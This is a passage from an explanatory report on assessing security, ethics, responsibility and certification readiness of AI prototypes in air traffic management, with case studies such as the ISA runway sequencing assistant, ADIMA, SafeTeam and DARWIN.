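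EASA's approach to the timing of tests suits AI better than SecRAM's. Many research projects end at TRL 6, so a project that follows SecRAM may finish with a full set of security documents and few tested controls. This may be acceptable for conventional software, since the company that develops the final product can test the controls later. But an attacker can damage a learned system while it is still in development. If somebody tampers with the drone team's training data at TRL 3 and the team keeps using the data, the finished model may carry damage that a test of the finished data link at TRL 8 would not find.

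The team should therefore protect its training data from the start, even while most other controls are only planned. It can record where each data set came from, limit who may change it and check regularly for unauthorized changes.

### What SecRAM lacks for AI

Lanzi and colleagues suggest that SecRAM could become a means of compliance for EASA's security objectives. A SESAR project would then be able to reuse its security assessment to show EASA that it meets those objectives. EASA would have to agree, and Lanzi and colleagues say SESAR must first improve the catalogues that support the method.

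The catalogues are a spreadsheet of typical assets, threats and vulnerabilities in air traffic systems. A team reads through them to find the entries that apply to its concept. Lanzi and colleagues say the catalogues need AI-based assets, threat scenarios for those assets, ways to reduce the risk, and links from the entries to regulatory requirements. For the drone adviser, an entry might list the training data as an asset and tampering as a threat. It would also include a control, such as recording every change, and the EASA objective that the control helps to meet. Without such entries, a team could check the whole spreadsheet carefully and never consider its training data.

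*Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), from the American industry association AIA, describes the main threats that such entries would have to cover. Attackers might tamper with the training data or the computers used to build the model. They might also copy a model in service to learn how it works, or create conditions in which the system bypasses the model. Some of these attacks do not change the program code, so searching the code for faults would not reveal them.

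The catalogues had problems before AI. Stelkens-Kobsch, Morlang and colleagues report in *Towards cybersecurity risk assessment for future ATM* that SESAR rarely updates them, that they concentrate on technical equipment, and that many projects struggle to find the relevant assets and threats in them. In *An evaluation of practitioners' perceptions of a security risk assessment methodology*, most users liked SecRAM but were less satisfied with the process of applying it in their projects. The method may therefore be sound enough to build on, but AI entries added to the catalogues would soon go out of date unless somebody maintained them.

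Several projects have worked on improvements. Stelkens-Kobsch and colleagues merged the catalogues with other lists of air traffic assets, including one from NASA. They had to reconcile different terms and levels of detail by hand, and concentrated on virtualisation and data sharing rather than AI. *Air Traffic Management Security in the Digital Age* presents a version of SecRAM that traces how an attack's effects spread from one system to another. Engage's *Collaborative cyber security management framework* set out to make the method more quantitative, so that analysts could use networks of linked probabilities. Both ideas would suit the drone adviser, since an attack on one delivery company could reach the city's system through their shared connection. But a project at TRL 3 would have little data for estimating the probabilities.

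The proposal matters most for systems on the ground. Aircraft manufacturers already have security standards, including EUROCAE's *ED-202B Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), which covers deliberate electronic interference with aircraft. In February 2024 AIA found no equivalent for ground software. It also warned that the committees writing aviation's AI standards had considered accidental errors but not deliberate attacks, and urged them to correct this omission in the first edition. If EASA accepted an improved SecRAM, the developers of a drone adviser or a tower assistant would have at least one recognised method.

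### A security check that creates a hazard

Safety and security usually support each other, but Stroeve and colleagues point out that a security measure can harm safety, for example by hiding information that people need. Requiring the drone adviser to check the sender of every position report could do this.

Ignoring any report that fails the check would protect the adviser against false helicopter reports. But a real helicopter could also fail the check, perhaps because a technician forgot to renew its digital certificate. If this happened in one crossing in 500, the adviser would ignore a real helicopter twice a year. Unless the coordinator noticed, two drones a year would enter a protected area, which is unacceptable under the team's own matrix. A security specialist might miss this problem and approve the check, because it works as intended.

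A better design would keep the unverified helicopter on the display, mark it clearly as unverified and still recommend that nearby drones stop. An attacker could then halt deliveries by faking helicopters, but could not use the check to hide a real one. The team would accept some economic harm in return for a lower risk of collision. A SecRAM assessment would include that harm, while one based on EASA's guidance would concentrate on safety.

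The new design also needs its own hazard study, since a drone that hovers to avoid a nonexistent helicopter may run low on battery and have to land in a street. The 2022 handbook's rule against trading safety or security for environmental benefits can't settle a conflict between safety and security. The practical answer is to treat each new security control as a design change and put it through the HAZOP with the security specialist present.

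## How can ethics and responsibility be assessed at an early stage?

People often confuse research ethics with system ethics in a research project. Research ethics concerns how a team treats trial participants, including whether they consent, who sees their data and whether a review board has approved the plan. System ethics concerns how the product would affect the people who use or depend on it.

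The storm tool, an invented example, proposes routes around thunderstorms to air traffic controllers. In a trial, the team records which faulty proposals each controller accepts. Research ethics requires the team to ask the controllers' permission and to protect the results. Once in service, the tool might keep the same record every day. Whether an employer may use that record to discipline a controller is a question of system ethics that approval of the trial does not settle.

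HUCAN compared SESAR's and EASA's rules, including those on ethics, but the two organisations mostly mean different things by the word. SESAR runs a research programme, and its ethics rules mainly concern how research is conducted, whereas EASA's ethics-based assessment concerns the system. A project could therefore satisfy SESAR on ethics and reach TRL 6 with little of the evidence that EASA wants, apart from some on data protection, where their work overlaps. AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) describes a way to avoid this, in which developers build legal, ethical and moral requirements into the design, development and monitoring of a system.

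### The EU's checklist and EASA's version

EASA's assessment goes back to a group of experts that the European Commission appointed. In 2019 the group set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

- oversight: people can make their own decisions and supervise the system
- robustness: the system works safely and reliably
- privacy: developers and operators handle data properly, especially personal data
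- transparency: people can find out how the system reaches its results
- fairness: the system does not discriminate against anyone
- well-being: the system does not harm society or the environment
- accountability: somebody answers for what the system does

In 2020 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI turned its seven requirements for trustworthy AI into a questionnaire, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which organisations can use voluntarily to assess themselves. An online version gives a score for each requirement and recommends improvements.

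EASA calls the seven requirements "gears" and has reworded some of the questions for aviation. Under its objective ET-01, the applicant should perform an ethics-based assessment of any system that uses machine learning. Much of this assessment refers back to the rest of the guidance, because EASA considers that its other objectives already cover robustness, transparency and most of the questions on human oversight. Fairness may not be relevant to every system, and an applicant who finds no effect on it records that.

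Some of the questions fall outside EASA's remit. Another European or national authority would have to judge a tool's effects on jobs and society. Parts of the accountability gear are also excluded, so an applicant could meet all of EASA's objectives without having settled who would be liable after an accident.

The other seven ethics objectives are more specific. The last two columns of this table are estimates of what a prototype team could do about each.

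| Objective | What the applicant should do | What a team can do early | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-02 | Ensure there is no risk of overreliance, attachment, addiction or manipulation | Test whether users notice faulty advice | Whether they still notice after months of good advice |
| ET-03 | Comply with data protection law | Decide what personal data the tool needs | Checks on the data it collects in service |
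| ET-04 | Avoid unfair bias that could harm performance or safety | Check whose data the model learns from | Error rates for the full range of real users |
| ET-05 | Tell users that they are dealing with AI and what it records about them | Write the notice and try it on users | Very little |
| ET-06 | Analyse effects on the environment and human health | Estimate the energy that training uses | Effects on traffic, noise and emissions |
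| ET-07 | Identify new skills that users need, and close gaps in training | Compare the old tasks with the new ones | Whether the training works on the job |
| ET-08 | Assess the risk that users lose skills, and reduce it | List the tasks that the tool takes over | How much skill users actually lose |

These objectives may not stay grouped under ethics. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of EASA slides from November 2025, includes a plan to move overreliance to the human factors requirements and the notice to users to the explainability requirements. A team that looks only under "ethics" in the final rules could miss both.

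### What a team can answer early

The assessment starts with the division of roles, because other answers depend on it. At TRL 2 the storm team can already say whether the controller or the tool chooses the route. If the team later gives that choice to the tool, the design moves from level 2A to 2B, for which EASA expects stricter measures against skill loss.

The team can also use the division of roles to predict skill loss. Suppose a controller now plans 200 storm routes a year and would accept 95 per cent of the tool's proposals. That leaves 10 routes a year to plan by hand, which may be too few to stay in practice. EASA suggests regular training in a controlled environment, with a final test of whether skills are still adequate. The team can plan for this long before anyone can measure the loss.

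EASA accepts reliance on a system but not overreliance, where the user can no longer oversee it, and wants tests to verify that users still can. The storm team's trials with faulty proposals are such a test, but the results probably overestimate how well controllers would oversee the system in service. Controllers saw many faulty proposals in a short time during the trials. In service, only one proposal in 1,000 would be faulty, and controllers might check less carefully after months without seeing one.

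Unfair bias is harder to assess early. Software that turns pilots' radio calls into text might transcribe some accents less accurately than others, which would be unfair and could be dangerous. Developers can check which accents their recordings include, but they will encounter the full range of pilots only in real traffic.

The tool's effects on jobs depend on how employers use it. An employer might handle more traffic with the same staff, or the same traffic with fewer people. The storm team can ask a future operator which it intends, but the operator may later change its plans.

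People can also judge a system from a description, before anyone has built it. EASA tried this in a survey of 231 aviation professionals, which Waller summarises in *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*. Respondents rated their comfort with eight situations, their trust in the AI and their willingness to accept it. Their ratings averaged 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. For the risk of skill loss, 89 per cent saw a need for regulation and about 77 per cent wanted EASA to oversee it, the highest share among the situations with published results.

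Most respondents had more than ten years of experience, so they know which skills are at stake. But the survey is less informative about newcomers who would learn the job with the tool. Stroeve and colleagues warn that new controllers who use such a tool regularly may never develop the experience they need to overrule it.

An average survey score of 4.4 gives a designer little to work with. EASA's full report, *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, also covers what would change respondents' minds about uses such as monitoring pilots' physiological data, and designers can turn answers of that kind into requirements.

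### Four ratings of one system

Treating ALTAI scores as measurements would be a mistake, as Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud show in *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, a 2026 study from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. The study assessed an off-the-shelf product recommender on a Norwegian website for used goods. Because the recommender was a finished commercial component and not critical to safety, the study is only indirect evidence about prototypes in aviation.

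Three researchers, with expertise in human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, studied ALTAI together, tried one of its seven sections and discussed the questions they found unclear. Each then completed the questionnaire independently. Two senior employees of the company that runs the website completed a fourth assessment together.

The results still differed greatly. On transparency, one researcher gave the system zero, the other two gave it about 3, and the company gave it about 4. One researcher's score for fairness was also zero. The clearest agreement was on technical robustness and safety, which scored low in all four assessments.

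Tokas and colleagues suggest several causes. The researchers had no access to the model's documentation, its training data or any tests for bias. The company had bought the component and could not answer several questions about its inner workings. ALTAI has no "don't know" option, so the raters had to guess. Many questions were vague, and some required value judgements on which well-informed people can disagree. The study cannot separate the effects of these causes.

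A team that builds its own prototype should have less trouble with missing documents, since it chose the model and collected the data. Tokas and colleagues therefore think that ALTAI works best for systems that an organisation develops itself or whose supplier is fully open about them. But a prototype team may be unable to answer a question because nobody has made the relevant decision yet. The storm team doesn't know who will operate its tool, so any score for accountability would partly describe a hypothetical organisation. The team would do better to answer "not decided" and note which decision would settle the question.

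The study recommends using ALTAI to structure a discussion rather than to obtain a definitive score. Raters should come from different fields, include developers and users where possible, and go through the questions more than once. They should write down their disagreements, which may reveal a gap in the evidence or an ambiguous question. Tokas and colleagues also want the tool to record how confident each rater is and to link every recommendation to the answers that led to it.

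The company found the exercise "very little useful" for evaluating the quality of its recommender, partly because the questions seemed intended for firms that develop their own algorithms. The researchers valued the discussion more. They expect the lessons about how to run an assessment to carry over to critical fields such as transport, but not the scores or the specific concerns.

### An ethics assessment during design

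Another method, Z-Inspection, relies less on scores. Specialists from several fields examine how people would use a system in a particular setting, discuss with its developers the problems they find, and relate these problems to the same seven requirements.

Happonen (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Innovation*, studied its use in a Nordic research project on federated learning with clinical records. In federated learning, each hospital trains a shared model on its own records and passes on only the changes to the model, so the records stay in the hospital. The systems assessed included one from Norway and one from Denmark. For these two, the assessors drew claims from information the developers had given in design studies, and set out the evidence for each claim and the reasoning that connected the evidence to the claim.

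For the storm tool, one claim might be that controllers will still be able to plan routes without it. The evidence could be a plan for monthly simulator practice, and the reasoning could be that monthly practice is enough to maintain the skill. A reviewer could then object that nobody has tested that assumption. An ALTAI score of 3 for human oversight would give the reviewer much less to examine.

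The Nordic assessment produced priority actions and recommendations for the project. Happonen then proposed more broadly that project managers include such assessments in every phase, from initiation to closing. Happonen, who worked on the project for four months, concludes that this is feasible and necessary. The case is better evidence that it is feasible than that it is necessary, because a single project cannot show how its systems would have turned out without the assessment.

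### Who answers for a mistake

ALTAI includes questions about accountability, but it does not determine who would answer for a particular accident. HUCAN's toolbox includes a method for this, covering responsibility, accountability and liability.

Stroeve and colleagues describe responsibility as accepting the consequences of one's decisions in a task, and liability as being legally responsible. Accountability concerns who must answer to whom, and for what. Suppose a controller accepts a faulty route from an automated tool and the aircraft flies into a storm. The controller is responsible for the route. The safety director may be accountable to the board for how the organisation introduced the tool. A court might find the controller, the employer or the manufacturer liable. With so many people involved, it may be hard to establish who was at fault.

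The assessors first describe the operation, the equipment, the stakeholders, the applicable law and who answers to whom. They then choose scenarios in which something goes badly wrong, often from an existing safety or security assessment. For each scenario, they work out who is involved, what each person's duties are and who might be liable. They report any unclear duties or excessive legal risks, and may recommend changes to the procedures, the organisation or the use of the tool.

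Much of the information comes from questioning the organisation that would use the system. Stroeve and colleagues suggest asking, for example, who is in charge of testing and maintenance, how staff learn to recognise the AI's errors, and what happens to the controller and the system's logs after an incident. They also ask whether the organisation's "just culture", its policy of not punishing honest mistakes, still protects people who follow or reject AI advice.

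In the storm team's third trial, controllers missed one faulty proposal in ten. At that rate, about 10 of every 100,000 rerouted flights would enter a storm because a controller missed a faulty proposal. Another five would enter one because nobody noticed a lost message. In two-thirds of these cases, then, the controller would have agreed with the tool's mistake.

Stroeve and colleagues think it may be too simple to hold the controller liable at level 2A just because the controller is in command. People naturally come to rely on a tool that is nearly always right, especially if it lets their employer increase traffic. Under just culture, it is unfair to blame a controller if another controller would probably have done the same.

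Early trials could provide evidence about responsibility. If eight out of ten controllers accepted the same faulty route in the simulator, it would be hard to blame one controller for accepting a similar route in service. But the record would show that the developer and the employer knew about the weakness, which might increase their liability. Companies could therefore have a reason to avoid such trials unless authorities require them.

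Stroeve and colleagues place this analysis at TRL and HRL 4 to 9. They don't explain the lower limit, but it may be because the method needs detailed accident scenarios and an organisation with defined roles, and a concept at TRL 2 or 3 usually has neither. Even at TRL 4, the storm team had to postpone assessing liability because it had no operator. Before TRL 4, a team can use safety scanning, which raises broader questions about responsibility and accountability from TRL 1.

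The analysis can be quick. It took two people about a day for the runway assistant ISA, although it left open whether responsibility and liability were acceptable. The law is also uncertain because AI of this kind is not yet used operationally in aviation. Stroeve and colleagues recommend testing the legal arguments in mock cases before an accident happens.

### Can a system fail an ethics assessment?

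A sceptic could object that ethics criteria have no pass mark, so a team can always find a way to satisfy them. Some of EASA's wording supports this. Waller lists a requirement for the new rules that level 2 systems should not have "socially unacceptable characteristics", and two assessors could easily disagree about what that means. ET-02, by contrast, is too strict to satisfy, because it allows no risk of overreliance and no team could prove that its system carries none.

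Developers also interpret ethics principles in their own ways. In *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition*, Bayerl et al. (2026) looked for practical ways to apply these principles in six European use cases. They suggest that the principles' meaning may be much less fixed for researchers and developers than abstract frameworks imply.

The objection is too broad, however, because some ethical requirements can be checked directly. An assessor can check whether a tool tells users that it records their decisions, and whether it complies with data protection law. For other questions, a team can set its own pass mark by comparing the new system with current practice. Suppose that, before the storm tool arrives, controllers plan an acceptable route by hand in 90 per cent of simulator exercises. The team could require that they still do so in at least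 85 per cent after six months of using the tool, in which case a result of 70 per cent would be a fail.

Somebody has to decide that a drop of five percentage points is tolerable. This is a value judgement, as was the storm team's decision to accept up to 25 storm entries per 100,000 flights. Tokas and colleagues note that research on risk management also treats acceptable risk as partly a question of values. In practice, though, aviation has long experience of agreeing on safety limits and very little of agreeing on limits for skill loss.

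The objection is strongest for effects on jobs and society. Better information can establish how a tool would affect employment, but people may still disagree about whether the change is acceptable. An early assessment can record who would gain, who would lose and who made the decision, but it can stop a project only if someone with the power to stop it objects. EASA leaves these questions to other authorities, which may not hear of the tool until it is nearly finished. At the prototype stage, the decision therefore rests mainly with the funder and the future operator.

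## What happened when criteria were tried on prototypes?

Stroeve and colleagues tried out HUCAN's procedure on the runway assistant ISA. Unlike the storm tool and the drone adviser, which are fictional, ISA is a real system and can show how early assessment works in practice. Their account covers two stages of the design, seven assessment methods and seven of the ten performance areas. Other teams have tried certification criteria on prototypes in less depth.

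### How ISA became the test case

Stroeve and colleagues had good access to the HAIKU project and decided to use one of its six prototypes. They chose ISA and passed over the other five for these reasons:

| Prototype | TRL | EASA level | Why they passed it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant for a lone pilot startled by a sudden event, such as a lightning strike | 5 | 1B | Single-pilot operation is not current practice, which would add uncertainty |
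| Assistant for finding an alternative airport | 4 | 2A/2B | Key parts were commercially confidential |
| Traffic coordinator for drones and air taxis | 2 | 3A | It was immature and contained no AI |
| Dashboard for analysing incidents at London Luton Airport | 7 | 1A | Its low level of automation offered little challenge |
| Chatbot that helps passengers avoid infection in airports | 6 | 1A | Its low level of automation offered little challenge |

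ISA had a fairly high level of automation (2A) and a fairly mature design. Licensed controllers had used it in a realistic simulator, and senior managers knew it well enough to answer questions about accountability.

These are sensible reasons for choosing an illustration, but they also favoured a case where the procedure was likely to go smoothly. The traffic coordinator would have been a harder test because it had the least settled design and the highest level of automation. A good result with ISA is therefore weak evidence about prototypes at TRL 2 or level 3. As the confidential assistant shows, a company may also not want outsiders to examine or publish the details that an assessment needs.

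### How ISA changes a sequence

ISA has two models for predicting landing times, one for each runway direction. Both use gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The developers trained them on the 1,000 hours of simulator exercises. The optimisation program then combines the predictions with departure information, such as taxi times and take-off slots, and with each aircraft's wake turbulence category. It proposes an order for at most the next three aircraft.

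Suppose a Ryanair flight is due to land first, a KLM flight to take off second and a British Airways flight to land third. The British Airways flight approaches too fast, and ISA detects this farther out than a controller normally would. If the order stayed the same, the KLM flight might have to abort its take-off and the British Airways flight might have to break off its landing and "go around" for another attempt. ISA therefore moves the British Airways flight to second place and gives its speed as the reason. A controller who thinks there is enough time can still clear the KLM flight to depart, and ISA then restores the old order.

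The designers planned six levels of explanation, from a headline for a busy controller to a full account for a data analyst. They did not pursue the two most detailed levels.

### Turning objectives into tests

ISA's developers chose several EASA objectives on explanations and on teamwork between people and AI. They rewrote each one as something that ISA had to do in the simulator. Stroeve and colleagues give four examples:

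| EASA's objective | ISA's version | What controllers reported |
|---|---|---|
| HF-05: identify a poor strategy in a complex situation and argue for a better one | Recognise a poor sequence that results from the controller's actions and suggest a better one | Some found that ISA adapted well when pilots ignored instructions; others gave no specific feedback |
| HF-28: tolerate users' errors | Adjust to the controller's inputs and keep recommending sequences | All agreed that ISA adapted to their decisions |
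| EXP-11: present explanations clearly and unambiguously | Show explanations of sequences and changes | Most feedback on clarity was positive |
| EXP-15: define when explanations are available, given the urgency and the user's needs | Explain changes with minimum delay and offer more detail as needed | The timing was mostly right, but some wanted more time to react |

The new versions of the criteria are easier to test, but HF-28 no longer includes its hardest part, EASA's requirement that the system tolerate errors. ISA only had to keep working after any input. It adapts to every decision a controller makes, including bad ones. To guard against this, it blinks and shows an exclamation mark when a controller does something that looks unsafe, but after the simulations, controllers asked the developers to clarify what these signals meant.

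EXP-11 changed similarly, from requiring clear explanations to requiring only that explanations be present. The developers asked controllers about clarity, but the reported results show whether controllers liked the explanations, not whether they understood them correctly. Both examples suggest that someone outside the design team should compare the rewritten objectives with the originals before testing begins.

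### What each method found and cost

| Method | Approximate effort | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety scanning | 2 people, 1 day | Topics for further work, such as controllers' skills and complacency |
| User requirements analysis | 10 people, 5 days | A division of tasks between controller and ISA, and requirements for the display |
| Task analysis | 4 people, 2 days | A timeline of each scenario, for use in the HAZOP |
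| HAZOP | 6 or 7 people, 1 day | Hazards and possible safeguards |
| Human factors checklist | 6 people, 1 day | Answers on 95 requirements |
| Simulation with controllers | 8 people, 90 days | Results on the rewritten objectives, and a list of improvements |
| Responsibility, accountability and liability analysis | 2 people, 1 day | Strengths and gaps in the organisation's plans |

If everyone worked full-time for the whole period, the simulation took 720 person-days and the other six methods together took 75. The true figure for the simulation is probably lower, because the 90 days include preparation and analysis. Even so, a team that can't run a simulator campaign could do most of the other work.

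In the user requirements analysis, controllers and supervisors first discussed what they wanted from a new tool. They later looked at still images of the display in normal traffic, bad weather and emergencies. Their comments led to requirements for features such as colour coding and message length.

For the task analysis, the team recorded what was happening at each moment, what ISA had calculated and what the controller probably believed. The HAZOP group could then look for moments when the controller's beliefs differed from the facts. The group, which met in Madrid, included three controllers who had already used ISA and the product owner, who was also a tower supervisor. No data scientists attended, so the group studied what ISA displays and how controllers respond, but not the calculations behind the display.

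The participants thought that if ISA failed to detect an aircraft approaching too fast, a controller would deal with it, though perhaps a little late. They considered it more serious if ISA raised a false alarm and proposed an unnecessary change, because this could create a dangerous sequence and damage trust in the tool. They recommended considering a short delay before ISA changes a sequence, training controllers to spot false alarms, and testing whether they do.

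By the end of the day, the controllers and the product owner felt they could compensate for ISA's failures. Their confidence may help the tool gain acceptance, but nobody had yet measured whether controllers would notice a false alarm.

The checklist came from HAIQU, an app with 180 human factors requirements from EASA's guidance and other sources. The assessors selected 95 that suited ISA's level of automation and maturity. They left out training and organisational readiness, which they considered more appropriate for TRL 7 to 9. The design team then answered the questions in a one-day meeting with human factors specialists.

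ISA generally complied well, but it did not indicate how certain its predictions were and could not show which data it had ignored. The team agreed that later versions could include both. The checklist is quick because the developers answer it themselves, so a "yes" is reliable only if they know their system well.

The simulation took place in spring 2025. Eight controllers, with between 3 and 17 years of experience, each worked alone through a long scenario that included a busy period of 40 landings and take-offs an hour. ISA ran on a laptop, and the controllers could choose whether to use it. Researchers then interviewed them.

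The controllers valued ISA as an extra safety net and liked its explanations. They wanted more visible changes, sounds for critical warnings and faster updates. Several found ISA too cautious to improve efficiency, partly because controllers differ in how closely they like to space aircraft. Stroeve and colleagues say that ISA would have to learn each controller's way of working to do better, but HUCAN's procedure doesn't cover systems that keep learning in service. Even letting controllers adjust ISA themselves could create a legal problem if an accident happened after a controller had chosen smaller margins.

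To analyse responsibility and accountability, a safety specialist put 40 questions to a director of the air traffic organisation helping to develop ISA. The director imagined that two aircraft had nearly collided on the runway after ISA entered service, and that the story had reached the national media. In this scenario, the safety director would lead the response, the controller would temporarily stop work, and the organisation would suspend ISA while specialists checked it.

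The organisation doesn't yet use AI in its operations, so the director's answers were mostly plans. Stroeve and colleagues say a real assessment would ask for evidence such as competency descriptions, risk assessment results and formal notes of meetings with users. The interview was still useful at this stage because it led the director to consider some matters for the first time.

### The ratings

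Stroeve and colleagues rated ISA at two stages. The first design (D1), at TRL 4, had early versions of the sequencing program and display. The developers compared its sequences with those controllers produced in the same exercises. The final design (D2) worked in real time and was tested in the 2025 simulation.

| Performance area | D1, at TRL 4 | D2, at TRL 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Any of the three ratings | Tolerable or acceptable |
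| Resilience | Any of the three ratings | Tolerable or acceptable |
| Human factors | Any of the three ratings | Tolerable or acceptable |
| Accountability | Any of the three ratings | Tolerable or acceptable |
| Responsibility | Any of the three ratings | Any of the three ratings |
| Liability | Not assessed | Unacceptable or tolerable |
| Efficiency | Not assessed | Tolerable |

At D1, the assessors could not rule out any rating in the five areas they covered. By D2, they had ruled out "unacceptable" for four of them. The criteria were relative to current operations, but Stroeve and colleagues give no numerical thresholds and call the ratings illustrative. Another group of assessors might have drawn the boundaries differently.

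There was no progress on responsibility between the two stages. The organisation had clear reporting lines, but nobody had defined what ISA's developers would be responsible for. Controllers might also come to rely on ISA even though they would remain responsible for every sequence.

Stroeve and colleagues considered liability for several kinds of accident. The two most difficult kinds were accidents where the controller follows bad advice and accidents where the controller rejects good advice. At level 2A, the controller made the final decision and could be liable in both cases. A better display might make such accidents rarer, but it would not settle who is liable.

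### Why ISA could not move to TRL 7

Stroeve and colleagues decided that ISA was not ready for TRL 7, where controllers would test it in a working tower, because too many design problems remained. They recommended retraining the landing-time model with data from real operations, showing how certain each proposal is, and giving explanations earlier. They also recommended that controllers sometimes work without ISA to keep their skills. The developers and managers accepted all the recommendations.

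These changes might not be enough for the design to advance. HUCAN's procedure requires every assessed area to be at least tolerable with sufficient certainty, and neither responsibility nor liability had met that standard. The organisation can define the developers' duties fairly soon, but it can't settle the law on its own.

The trial also left open how controllers would detect ISA's errors. The safety scan found that the team needed to explore this, and the HAZOP group then recommended a test with false alarms, either in a later simulation or in training at TRL 7 or above. The 2025 simulation came after the HAZOP but did not include the test, and Stroeve and colleagues still list it as a possible improvement.

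This was a missed opportunity, because the controllers were already in the simulator. Giving each controller one false alarm would have shown whether they commonly missed them, though eight trials would have been too few to show that misses were rare. Even if all eight controllers had noticed, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of false alarms that controllers miss would have been 31 per cent.

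### What the ISA trial can prove

The trial shows that a team can apply HUCAN's procedure to a real prototype and get specific design advice from it. Stroeve and colleagues did not compare the procedure with another approach, so we don't know whether it leads to better designs. Much of the evidence came from HAIKU's own development work, including the simulation, so HAIKU's developers might have found the same problems without HUCAN. Stroeve and colleagues recommend using the procedure in real design cycles next.

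The evidence was almost entirely qualitative. The trial left out three performance areas, including security, so it did not test SecRAM or any other security method on ISA.

The assessors were also close to the system. Stroeve and Everdij helped develop HUCAN's procedure, and Kirwan helped create the HAIQU checklist. Members of HAIKU explained the results to them, and the director they relied on for accountability worked for an organisation with an interest in ISA. This closeness gave them details an outsider might never have obtained, and they published many unfavourable findings. But they were poorly placed to judge whether their methods were easy to use or whether a sceptical authority would accept the results.

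### ADIMA and the Overarching Properties

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) applied two sets of criteria to ADIMA, a very different system that recognises which device somebody has connected to an aircraft's shared computer. As a proof of concept, the researchers used coloured LEDs, which have distinct electrical characteristics. One neural network checks whether a device resembles those in its training data, and another identifies the type. The computer then assigns a suitable task to the device.

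The safety assessment showed that the consequences of an ADIMA error depend heavily on the type of error. Mistaking one LED colour for another has no effect on safety, but treating some other device as an LED and sending it the wrong commands could start a fire, which the researchers classed as catastrophic. They also found that a complete failure would be hazardous for emergency lighting but not for ordinary cabin lighting. They therefore called for emergency lighting to have redundant parts of different designs, so that a single fault could not disable the whole system.

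The researchers first followed EASA's learning assurance process. They report that ADIMA complied with the process and met key objectives, but that many of EASA's objectives did not apply because the guidance centres on human users. ADIMA works without a controller or pilot who needs an explanation. The emergency lighting version would also be too critical for EASA at present, since it needs assurance level A and EASA allows machine learning in airborne equipment only up to level C.

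They then used the Overarching Properties, a framework that a working group developed with NASA and the FAA. It replaces a long list of objectives with three properties:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is correct and complete compared with what people actually want.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the specification says in foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the specification does not require has no unacceptable effect.

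The applicant argues that the system has each property, and breaks the argument into smaller claims until evidence directly supports each one. A reviewer looks for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false even though the evidence seems to support it. For example, an applicant might cite excellent laboratory results as evidence that ADIMA recognises LEDs. A possible defeater is that old LEDs in a cold cabin behave differently from those in the laboratory.

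Luettig and colleagues found several defeaters in ADIMA's machine learning this way. The framework seems useful for unusual prototypes because a team can apply it even where a standard list fits badly. But an inexperienced team could miss a defeater that a detailed objective would have covered. The researchers carried out both assessments themselves, so the trial doesn't show whether EASA or the FAA would have accepted the arguments.

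### SafeTeam's three assistants

Regulators reviewed the European project SafeTeam's three digital assistants while developers were still working on them. The UK Civil Aviation Authority reviewed the assistants for air traffic controllers and airline pilots, and the Spanish authority, AESA, reviewed the one for drone operators. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) reports that the developers adopted some of the regulators' recommendations during the project.

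The controllers' assistant forecasts how complex traffic will be in a part of the airspace. The UK authority found that the tool could not detect a gradual decline in its accuracy and did not show how uncertain a forecast was. The tool also did not account for differences in procedure between regions or in experience between controllers. The authority noted that regulators have no dedicated approval route for a tool that only gives advice at the planning stage, so some of the uncertainty about approval was outside the developers' control.

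The pilots' assistant warns when an approach to the runway is likely to become unstable, for example because the aircraft is flying too fast. The developers used flight data for the Airbus A320 from airlines including Iberia and Pegasus. UK officials visited the Technical University of Munich, watched a simulator demonstration and worked through test scenarios with the developers. The officials found that the data came from a limited set of airports and airlines, and that the assistant warned pilots without suggesting what to do.

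Pilots in focus groups questioned whether they needed the assistant, saying they usually recognise an unstable approach already and know how to correct it. An assistant could meet every objective on explanations and data and still add little, so a team should ask future users whether they need a tool before collecting evidence for certification.

The drone assistant uses records of past flights to estimate the risk of a mid-air collision. Drone operators could use these estimates to support an application to fly. The tool marks areas without enough data as "unknown", but an operator might misread them as safe. It also misses aircraft that do not transmit their position, and its models use data from one part of France. AESA's review also found gaps in the rules and recommended that EASA specify how much traffic data an operator needs, how good the data must be, and what collision probability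 is low enough.

The project had expected the pilots' assistant to reach TRL 6, but the review described the technology as still in a "discovery phase", with large gaps in human factors and readiness for certification. The SafeTeam Consortium concluded that it was too early for regulators to take a position on the assistants and that a formal review should take place closer to live trials.

The developers received specific criticism while they could still act on it, but no indication that an authority would eventually approve the design. The reviewers also had ties to the project, since AESA and CAA International, the UK authority's international arm, were both members of the consortium.

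### DARWIN's gaps and challenges

DARWIN, another European project, is developing assistants that would let one pilot fly a commuter aircraft for all or part of a flight. One component divides tasks between the pilot and the automation. Others estimate the pilot's workload and detect whether the pilot is asleep or incapacitated. By the end of 2024, pilots had tried all of these components in the laboratory, and the components had reached TRL 4, according to CORDIS's *Digital Assistants for Reducing Workload & Increasing collaboratioN*.

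The project separates regulatory "gaps", where rules or guidance are missing, from "challenges", where they exist but cause difficulty for the technology. A prototype team can respond to a challenge by changing its design or collecting better evidence, but it may need the regulator to act before it can close a gap.

The gap between a prototype and certification guidance can change quickly. DARWIN's reasoning platform draws conclusions from stored knowledge and rules, an approach that EASA's 2024 guidance did not cover but its June 2026 draft does. CORDIS reports that the project explored the regulatory questions and coordinated with EASA's work where possible, but it does not list the gaps or describe how the analysis changed the design. DARWIN is therefore evidence that a team can start this analysis by TRL 4, but not that the analysis improved the prototype.

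### What HUCAN's experts thought

HUCAN also asked people outside its team to judge its work. Representatives of most of the SESAR projects then working on AI attended two workshops and described what they needed from research and certification. A second group later reviewed the results. It included regulators (among them EASA), developers, organisations that would use the systems, and research specialists.

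Lanzi and colleagues report that this expert group found the procedure sound and useful. Its members liked the idea of adding certification to the performance areas that aviation teams already assess, because teams would not need an entirely new method. They also generally endorsed the comparison between SESAR's rules and EASA's objectives.

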